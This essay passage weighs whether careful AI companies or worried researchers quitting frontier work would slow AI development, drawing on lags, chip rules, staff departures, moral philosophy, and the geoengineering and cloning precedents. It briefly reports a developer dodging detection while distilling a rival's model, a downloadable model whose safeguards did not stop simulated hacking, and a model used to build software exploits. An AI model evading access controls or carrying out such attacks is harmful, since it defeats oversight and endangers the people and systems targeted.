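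Downloadable models help the weakest followers most, because those developers can start from a good model instead of from nothing. The leaders keep their best models closed, so most of this help comes from other followers and would continue if the leaders left the field.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A follower sends a leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer the same way.

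Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one from Alibaba, the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1, but only 62% on hard science questions, against 72%. The smallest distilled model scored 34% on the science questions. Distillation also can't replace the long training stage in which a model learns from its own trial and error.

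Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3 and had kept switching its means of access to avoid detection. He called ordinary distillation fair but covert theft of American technology unacceptable, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. According to The Decoder, K3's weak results at hacking lend the accusation some support. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes rising tension between the two governments, which makes it harder for them to agree to stop frontier AI development together.

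Even if Kratsios is right, K3 can't have gotten all of its ability from Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 five weeks later, so Fable's answers probably affected only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models in the earlier stages.

A company that stopped building stronger models might keep selling the ones it had, and followers could keep distilling those until they caught up. They would then have no better models to copy, so in the formula their progress slows only from that point.

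### Chips, customers and capital

Followers would also gain from an exit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and if it stopped training, other companies could bid for much of that capacity. Rough estimates by Epoch AI, repeated on the podcast PodRocket, give Google about 25% of AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%. If Google stopped training, it would probably use most of its chips for search and advertising.

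The careless American developers don't seem to be short of chips. Meta has about as much computing power as OpenAI, by these estimates. SpaceX, which now runs xAI's business, owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These companies have been behind despite their chips, so the leaders' staff might help them more than extra chips would.

Most of Anthropic's customers would go to OpenAI and Google if they still sold frontier models. If those two companies had also left the field, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would divide up the largest market in the industry. Cloutier and colleagues thought Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could already do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. In July, K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5.

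Chinese developers have much less money. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A more serious problem is that they can't always buy chips even when they have the money.

#### The November chip rule

Until November, American law stopped companies from selling the most advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent them in other countries. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described Moonshot as seeking such a deal in Europe. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting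 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed or less, even with American leaders still there to copy.

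This is a forecast, and a company that wants licences has a reason to emphasise the harm. Companies may also get around the rule. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reported that Bloomberg had obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, while a frontier model needs tens of thousands. Chinese chips can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

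### Three exits

The delay depends mostly on who leaves. In the table, the lags are rounded measurements, the values of *k* are guesses, and the dangerous system is assumed to be 12 months away at the leaders' pace.

| Who stops | Lag of the best remaining developer (*L*) | Slowdown without the leaders (*k*) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader, such as Anthropic | 0 to 2 months | 1 | 0 to 2 months |
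| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 2 to 3 months | 1 to 1.5 | 2 to 9 months |
| Every American developer | 4 to 8 months | 1 to 2 | 4 to 20 months |

If only Anthropic left, OpenAI would immediately take the lead, and Google would still supply competition and ideas. This fits Karnofsky's expectation of a slight slowdown. The slowdown could be larger if Anthropic's unreleased models are well ahead of its public ones, or if its research is speeding up faster than its rivals'. Development would become only slightly less careful, because OpenAI's safety grades are nearly the same as Anthropic's.

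If all three leaders left, Meta or xAI could reach the frontier within three months, with plenty of chips and many new customers. They would then have to advance without a leader to follow, and neither has shown that it can do this for long. The true *k* could be higher than 1.5, but it could also be below 1, since careless developers might move faster once they had hired the leaders' researchers. To eliminate the delay with a three-month lag, they would have to progress a third faster than the leaders would have. That seems unlikely for companies that are still behind after years of lavish funding.

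An American halt would have to cover Meta and xAI too, so a norm probably couldn't produce it without a law. Chinese developers would then be in front, and how long they took to fill the gap would depend heavily on whether the United States kept restricting chips after it had stopped using them for frontier training. MIRI's estimate that an American pause would gain about six months is close to China's measured lag alone. If China stopped instead, the frontier would hardly slow down, since American companies had built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

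The estimated delay from an American halt also depends on how close a dangerous system is. If one is only three months away, the delay falls to between 4 and 11 months, because a slower pace has little time to add up.

### What a small group could do

The fear that a rogue group will build superintelligence whatever respectable companies do is separate from the fear that Meta or Moonshot would fill the gap. Whether the first fear is justified depends on what a small group can afford.

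Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. By the same rough arithmetic as for the treaty's chip limit, doing this in three months would take about 64,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing $2 billion. That price excludes buildings, electricity, staff and the experiments before the final run, which use most of a developer's computing power.

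A criminal gang or a cult might conceivably raise $16 million. That would buy about 500 H100s, enough to train a model like DeepSeek's R1 in three months if the group had the expertise. R1 alarmed investors in January 2025 but is now far behind the frontier. If better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a given model to about a third of the previous year's level, then in about four and a half years a model like Grok 4 would cost as little to train as R1 did. Meanwhile, frontier development is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. A small group that trains its own models will therefore be able to do more each year but will fall further behind the leaders.

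A group that can download a capable model has little reason to train its own. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match frontier models within a year. Larger downloadable models are more dangerous. When UK AISI and CAISI tested one of them, K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten tries it completed an entire simulated break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. In October Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 per attack.

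Defenders can use the time before downloadable models catch up with closed ones. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated this lead at four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten at the beginning of 2025. The lead would disappear if the new leading developer released its best model for anyone to download, as Moonshot and Z.ai have done. This is a strong reason to worry about an American halt that leaves Chinese developers free to continue. It is less of a concern if Meta or xAI takes the lead, since their recent leading models are closed.

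An exit by the leaders would, however, lower the risk from theft, at least until somebody else caught up. Someone who steals a frontier model avoids the whole cost of training it and needs only the hardware to run it, but a developer that has stopped building stronger models has nothing more powerful for a thief to take.

### How much the delay is worth

The short lags of Meta and xAI support the objection. In the first worked example, the risk from careless developers had to fall by nearly a third to make up for the loss of careful ones, and a delay of two or three months would hardly reduce it that much. The companies closest to filling the gap also already have the chips, which strengthens the objection.

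The longer estimates weaken this argument. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. A nine-month delay would come fairly close to that, provided that the researchers who left kept working on safety and the remaining developers used their findings.

Almost all of the estimate beyond two or three months depends on *k*, and the chip rule may soon provide a partial test of it. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release its next major model in January 2027, but it will have done much of the work before the rule took effect. The following release, due around July, will be more informative.

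## What happens when worried researchers refuse the work

No careful company has left the frontier, so nobody has seen how rivals would respond if one did. But individual researchers have left, and others have refused to join. Their choices provide some evidence about who replaces worried researchers and what the companies do next.

### A chemist with scruples

Bernard Williams's story of George, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), applies the adverse selection argument to a single job. George is a chemist who can take a job in chemical and biological weapons before a keener rival does. He has poor health and small children, and his wife has to support the family. The older chemist who offers to get him the job admits he is alarmed by the rival's zeal.

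If only consequences matter, George is as responsible for what his rival does after George refuses as for what he does himself. Williams called this negative responsibility. He objected that people build their lives around commitments, and opposing these weapons may be one of George's. A utilitarian would count that commitment as one satisfaction among many, which George must give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would raise the total. George's actions would then no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams considered an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense. He concluded that George would be right to refuse.

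Williams didn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. A researcher who joins an AI company to make it safer claims to be in Jim's position. But the researcher is only guessing that joining will make the company safer, whereas Jim knows that nineteen people will live if he shoots.

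Williams also set aside the effect of George's example on other people, because George was too obscure to influence anyone. A norm depends on that effect, and some AI researchers are well known. Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### "It makes no difference"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Jonathan Glover (1975) defended judging actions by their consequences, but thought that a scientist in George's position would often have good reason to refuse. He accepted that if an action truly makes no difference, its consequences can't make it wrong, but he thought people decide too quickly that their actions make no difference.

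One mistake is to treat a tiny harm as no harm. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit feels innocent, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Similarly, an engineer who brings superintelligence forward by an hour can't treat that hour as harmless if a thousand engineers together bring it forward by six weeks.

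The principle doesn't help if a substitute would do exactly the same work, so Glover turned to side effects. Someone who refuses can do something useful instead. Taking the job makes the research look more respectable to colleagues, while refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate and leaves the person free to campaign without seeming hypocritical. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and Glover doubted that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

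Side effects can also build on themselves, which Glover called spirals. For example, each person who abandons a failing currency gives others a reason to abandon it. Resignations might spread in the same way, and Fortune reported that Coxon asked other researchers to follow him. A spiral could also make companies more reckless. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, predicted in September 2026 that worried staff would all eventually leave the AI companies and those who remained would rush towards superhuman AI.

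Glover admitted that side effects won't always justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Few frontier AI researchers have that excuse, since most could earn a good living elsewhere.

He was less sympathetic to integrity as a reason in itself. People who refuse to take part in something they think is wrong may leave others to suffer the consequences. He could admire a traveller who couldn't bring himself to shoot a captive and still think the decision was wrong.

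### What a refusal takes away

Replaceability is usually less than complete, because a substitute is rarely identical.

Suppose Ana could do 10 units of work a year making company A's models stronger. She refuses, and A hires Ben from company B. Ben does 8 units, so A still gets 80% of the work Ana would have done. B replaces Ben with Cai, a newcomer to the field who does 7. Together the two companies do 15 units instead of the 18 they would have done with Ana, so the field loses 3 units, the difference between Ana's output and Cai's.

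If Ana takes Ben's old job at B instead, the total is still 18, so she has slowed company A but not the field.

If Ana's work makes AI safer, the same calculation counts against refusing, because the field loses 3 units of safety research when she refuses. The loss disappears if she can do equally useful safety research at a university or a nonprofit.

In Williams's story, the substitute works faster than George, so refusing speeds up the weapons research. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours think refusing is more likely to slow the work at AI companies, because a company's first choice is probably better at the job than its second, and high pay and rapid hiring suggest that talent is scarce. They also think replaceability is usually too hard to estimate to deserve much weight. But a less able substitute could still be more dangerous if only the first choice would have objected to a reckless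 release.

### Three answers to a job offer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, accepted a job at Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thought frontier AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the only good justification for trying was that somebody else would do it anyway.

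He still judged Anthropic good for the world on balance. He reasoned that a frontier company can set standards for the industry, study the strongest models and produce credible evidence of danger, but admitted he was less sure of this judgment than he would like. He also thought a person can do good work inside a company that does harm overall. Like Karnofsky, he rejected the argument that he should act as he would want every developer to act, because some developers would carry on regardless.

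Carlsmith accepted company shares for now, though he acknowledged they could bias him, and said he would leave if he came to think the move was a mistake. He supports a global halt until people understand how to build superintelligence safely. His choice is consistent with wanting a rule that binds everyone, but it would violate a norm that each person should stop now.

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025) told people like Carlsmith to quit. Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, had thought in 2016 that putting safety-minded people in OpenAI was worthwhile. She changed her mind after ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and investors to satisfy. She argued that one employee among a thousand won't change such a company and will be changed by it. She also argued that staff stop warning the public because they have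 signed agreements, want to keep their careers or trust their friends at work.

A reader asked Elmore what would happen if all the employees who shared her worries left and less worried people replaced them. She expected "almost nothing" to change at the companies, while the movement outside the companies would become clearer and more effective. If she is right, companies lose little caution when worried people leave, because those people never had much influence. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that her advice was overstated and probably harmful. He pointed out that working at a frontier company can give people expertise and a better platform for warnings.

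Joe Rogero also always advises engineers to refuse the work. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (June 2025), he responds to those who think they would be more safety-conscious than whoever took the job instead. He says their argument assumes that they won't do the job better than that person, and he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his "not being too good at my job". It also assumes that they will make the company safer and that they couldn't do more good by working on policy.

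He was also sceptical of staying to sound the alarm. Companies give their most sensitive information to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single event that outsiders recognise as proof of danger.

### When safety work makes models stronger

Rogero and Remmelt Ellen don't accept that safety jobs are an exception. Many jobs involve both making models more capable and preventing harm, such as by testing for dangerous abilities or finding ways to control models, although people usually distinguish the two by their intent. Training on human feedback began partly as safety research and then made chatbots good enough to sell. Rogero warned that developers can even use a test for a dangerous ability as a target for improving the model.

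Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) noted that much of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as risk assessments, policy and demonstrations, instead of working on alignment. They didn't call this a mistake, and neither works on alignment. But their observation means that a safety job at a frontier company may be only indirectly related to the problem of controlling superintelligence.

Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, from about February 2024, gives further reasons to refuse. Managers can move safety researchers to commercial work, and a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists, persuade politicians and reassure customers. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. On this view, adverse selection has an advantage, because the public finds it easier to condemn an industry once admirable people have left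 it.

One commenter predicted the opposite. They argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a company whose staff keep arguing that AI could kill everyone will take that danger more seriously than one where nobody does. They thought worried people should perhaps take even jobs making models more capable, since colleagues can't dismiss an engineer's fears as easily as those of someone who works only on safety. 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Ellen and continued to advertise jobs at these companies.

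Not all safety work is harmful, though Ellen is right that a job title isn't a good guide to a job's effects. A more accurate test for deception may help a company sell its model and also give it a reason not to release the next one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests of this kind. If every safety researcher had refused to work there, OpenAI might have had a weaker test or nobody willing to act on the result.

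Researchers have less need to take jobs at AI companies than they did when Ellen and Rogero wrote, because embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can now study some unreleased models without depending on an AI company for their salary.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to learn how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

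Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at technology companies in which idealistic employees speak out, then the company dissolves their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI dissolved his team too. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble".

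In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that the number of its staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The roughly 14 who left were little more than 1% of the company's workforce of over a thousand. If his estimate is right, their departure removed nearly half of the safety group but hardly reduced OpenAI's capacity to build models. Critics of the norm predict this sort of imbalance.

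It is harder to show that the departures made OpenAI less careful. By Leike's account, the company's priorities had already changed, so the loss of caution may have caused the departures. OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, but other developers weakened theirs too. Before the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, on-call staff advised that a test didn't need to be stopped. Nobody can know whether more experienced safety staff would have advised differently.

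But at least one worried leader's replacement turned out to be worried too. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios also reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in. By then, however, the dangers were much easier to see than in 2024, and OpenAI might have responded sooner if its original safety team had stayed.

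After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on alignment, and Kokotajlo founded a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Other organisations thus gained some of the caution that OpenAI lost. If a norm had led people like Leike to avoid frontier companies altogether, Anthropic would not have gained him, but he could have continued his research elsewhere.

### Three dismissals

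OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. They had not refused the work, and the two sides disagree about why they were fired.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

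Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had told him what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

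Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may have good reason to punish even a well-meant leak, and an employee who did nothing wrong may be unable to prove it without revealing more secrets. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI still signed its agreement with METR in November, so outside evaluators kept their access, though employees may now speak to them less freely.

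The dispute weakens the case for staying at a company to influence it, whichever account is true. Staff who try this can lose their jobs through their own mistakes or their employer's hostility, so a company can lose its cautious people even without a norm against frontier development.

### Whether stigma starves careless companies

When scrupulous people leave an AI company, they take their skills with them as well as their caution, and the company might not be able to replace them if its reputation is bad enough. This is the first step in Geoffrey Miller's proposal for slowing AI through stigma.

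In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated how many employees at each of four developers were still there two years after joining. The table lists these estimates alongside the companies' 2026 safety grades.

| Developer | Staff remaining after two years | Overall safety grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | C |
| OpenAI | 67% | C |
| Meta | 64% | D+ |

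SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

These figures fit the idea that researchers prefer careful employers, but they have other possible explanations. Anthropic was growing quickly, so it had many vacancies and its shares were likely to gain value. A larger company also has more people to lose. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, three would move to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. Engineers also liked Anthropic's coding models, and some may have joined for that reason.

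Pay and principle are hard to separate as motives. Anthropic has offered to match some early employees' donations of company shares three to one, for up to half of their holdings. A researcher who stays for the match is motivated by money they want to give away. Surveys that ask engineers to choose between hypothetical jobs with different salaries and safety records can isolate the effect of each, though people may give up less pay in practice than they say they would.

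Reports of individual moves don't settle the question either. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" but didn't say why he was leaving, according to CNN (2026). Two xAI co-founders quit within 24 hours the same week. PC Gamer named three others who had recently left Anthropic and seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. People who change employers, like Ana in her move to company B, don't necessarily slow the field.

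Coxon's case is clearer because he gave something up. He left the industry after only four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon about how seriously staff took the danger.

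Money can overcome at least some reluctance. According to Altman, Meta offered some OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses in 2025. Despite its poor safety grade, Meta recruited Shengjia Zhao, now its chief scientist. He has since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for the ability to slow AI down.

A company also needs only a small share of the people who could do the work. Suppose 100 researchers are qualified, and a careless company wants 10. If 70 refuse on principle, it can still fill every post from the other 30. If refusal is unrelated to ability and the company can hire the best people available, the average rank of its new staff goes from 5.5 to about 18, where 1 is the most able. That could slow the company considerably if a few exceptional people produce most of the important ideas.

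The effect on the race depends on which companies researchers refuse to work for. If they avoid only the careless companies, many will go to careful ones, which then have a better chance of staying ahead. If they avoid every frontier company, the careful ones may lose the most staff, because they have recruited people who take the danger seriously.

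## What happened when other technologies were stigmatised

Researchers and companies have also refused to work on other technologies that people around them condemned. Four questions help to compare these cases: who complied, who carried on, whether those who carried on had the means to succeed, and whether the result was worse than it would have been without the stigma. The last answer is always partly a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

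The cases are also a biased sample. If stigma stops a technology completely, journalists have little to write about, so the best-known cases tend to be ones where somebody kept developing it.

### Solar geoengineering

Harvard's David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned an experiment called SCoPEx to learn how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere. A balloon would release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust, such as chalk, and instruments would then pass through the plume to measure it. Foundations and philanthropists provided most of the money, according to Poulin's *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback*. In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on the project.

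The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in Arctic Sweden, in 2021. It would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles. But environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected to the technology itself and to the lack of consultation, and the team called off the flight. SCoPEx never flew, and in March 2024 two Harvard vice provosts, Shaw and Stock, announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment, which the team had suspended by the previous August.

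The opposition stopped the Swedish flight, but it may not have been the only reason the project ended three years later. Keutsch said it was time for "other innovative research avenues" in the same field, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*.

Two months after his announcement, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt another university project. The University of Washington had been spraying salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier as a step towards brightening clouds. Poulin notes that the council had not known about the project until The New York Times reported it.

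#### Parson's argument

Edward Parson, who runs a project on the law and policy of such interventions at UCLA, thinks the opponents made things worse by their own standards. His 2025 Legal Planet article, *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?*, argued that they had been "particularly effective" in rejecting research in publicly accountable settings. Public programmes were left short of money, and private funding came in, first from charitable foundations, which mostly behaved responsibly, and then from companies.

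Parson's argument resembles Victor's worry that a taboo would restrain only the responsible, but Parson was writing after the companies had appeared and could point to two of them.

Make Sunsets, a two-person start-up, began launching weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide from Baja California in 2022, without asking the Mexican government. It funds them by selling "cooling credits". After Mexico announced a ban, the company moved to Nevada and California. In 2025 it told the US Environmental Protection Agency that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total. By Parson's rough figures, cooling the planet would take about a million tonnes a year, roughly ten million times as much. He thinks the company could be helping or hurting, depending on whether people notice that its balloons are symbolic.

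Parson was more worried about Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company whose team includes former Israeli government nuclear scientists. It wants to patent a reflective particle and sell it to governments, along with the means of spreading and monitoring it. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that, until May 2026, outside scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements to study the company's technology. The particle turned out to be a tiny sphere of silica. A 2023 investor presentation described full-scale deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though Stardust says its thinking has changed.

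Stardust has raised $75 million, more than any government or foundation has spent or promised, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026).

| Funder | Spent and committed (millions of US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | 75.0 |
| UK government | 64.2 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 50.0 |
| Simons Foundation | 50.0 |
| US government | 26.5 |
| Australian government | 22.6 |

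SRM360 counted $87.5 million in SRM funding from all governments by the end of 2025. That total probably overstates public spending, because SRM360's *SRM Funding* (2026) reports that a later correction removed about $9.1 million for a German institute that worked mostly on other subjects.

#### Did the stigma bring in the companies?

The order of events only partly supports Parson's argument. Stardust entered the field in 2023 with $15 million from one investment firm, so the end of SCoPEx in 2024 can't have prompted its entry. The Swedish flight was cancelled two years before Stardust entered, and that might have prompted it. But nobody has shown that Stardust's founders or investors were responding to a gap in public research. Their business depends on governments deciding to cool the planet, and a successful Harvard experiment might have made that look more likely.

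Government funding had also started to fall before the fight over SCoPEx. It peaked in 2014, while private funding rose from 2016, according to the Salata Institute's *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018*. Harvard's research programme accounted for much of that rise, so the first private money paid for the sort of open, supervised research that Parson wants.

American politics may also explain the small public budgets. In 2021 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended a national research programme, but the federal government never funded it on the scale they proposed. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, quoted in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, says the government's "failure to invest" let private companies shape the field. Conspiracy theories about the sky and politicians who want less climate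 research of every kind contributed to that failure, and academic critics may have too.

Public programmes have since begun to recover, as Parson himself pointed out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has announced £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments of the kind that opponents stopped in Sweden. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* reports that Britain accounts for 94% of the money governments have committed from 2026 onwards. Foundations have committed about twice as much as governments over the same period, and SRM360 lists no new commercial commitments. These funding sources are evidence that stigma did not drive out accountable research for good.

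Supporters of an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. Bruggink, Low, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argued in *Solar geoengineering for profit* that geoengineering companies were a predictable result of market-driven climate policy and of technology billionaires promoting the research. Companies also build on what respectable scientists publish. Make Sunsets, for example, advertises the work of prominent researchers on its website. On this view, more public research would have given Stardust a better starting point and a more respectable product. The proposed agreement would also deny patents on the technology, which would hurt Stardust far more than it would hurt a university.

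Both accounts are plausible, and the evidence doesn't show which is right. The field is also so small that Stardust's two rounds of funding made up 28% of all spending on it by the end of 2025, so a few investors could have changed the mix whatever academics thought.

The careful researchers mostly stayed in the field. Harvard kept its solar geoengineering programme. Keith moved to the University of Chicago, where he leads a centre that will have ten permanent faculty members. He and a colleague, Daniele Visioni, have publicly disputed Stardust's safety claims. The stigma stopped an experiment, but the field's experts were still able to criticise the companies. AI researchers who gave up the subject altogether would not be able to do the same.

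#### What the companies could do alone

Neither company can cool the planet without help. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) found in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* that lowering global temperatures by 1°C by the middle of the century would require at least a hundred specialised aircraft flying without interruption for years. They concluded that only ten states have the technical means, and that only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition from other countries. Victor and his colleagues had worried about rich individuals as well as desperate governments, but a rich individual could not defend an airfield against a state that wanted to stop the flights.

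Stardust has technical problems too. Keith judged from its papers that its method of dispersing particles was still "a few orders of magnitude" short of practical use. In December 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that the company had only 13 months of cash left.

So far the stigma has probably harmed public knowledge somewhat, but not the climate. A government that considered cooling the planet in 2030 would have little open data from experiments in the stratosphere, and might have to rely on a company that profits if the government goes ahead. Keith and Visioni fear that such companies will oversell their products and lobby governments to buy them. These problems would matter much more if a powerful state were impatient to cool the planet. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) describes states and companies increasingly seeking a strategic edge in the field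 while regulation lags.

The stigma around geoengineering is fading. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberate climate intervention, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within days politicians and scientists were condemning the idea of cloning a person. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in March. Britain banned it in 2001, as did many other countries around that time, though the United States never passed a federal ban. Geoffrey Miller cites the stigma against human cloning as one precedent for stigma against AI.

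Mainstream laboratories avoided human reproductive cloning, but a few people on the fringe pursued it. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised independent DNA tests but never provided them. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori had claimed earlier that year that a patient was pregnant with a clone, but he never produced a baby. In January 2004 Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, announced that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. He later said she had not become pregnant.

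Careful people stopped the work while careless people continued, as the objection to an AI norm predicts, but those who continued made no progress. Whether this counts as a success for the norm depends on how hard the task was.

Cloning a human was extremely hard in 2002. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died young or had serious defects. Monkeys were harder to clone than sheep. Researchers didn't obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. A South Korean team had claimed to do so in 2004, but it had faked the results. If the world's best laboratories couldn't make a healthy cloned embryo, Clonaid would have failed with or without a norm against cloning.

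Technical difficulty has become a weaker explanation for the apparent absence of human cloning in recent years. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported that they had cloned two macaques, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A fertility clinic with comparable skills could conceivably try the same with people, though this would do terrible harm to the women involved and to any children who survived. No one has credibly reported such an attempt. Disapproval, law and a shortage of customers now seem to be more important reasons than difficulty.

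The norm also helped to keep cloning difficult. Much of the skill is tacit, so people can't get it from published papers and have to learn it by practising beside someone who has it. The people who had it refused to help Clonaid. In the earlier formula for how long followers take without a leader, this would be a very large *k*. Their refusal could have this effect because they abstained before anyone had cloned a person, so there was no finished product to copy.

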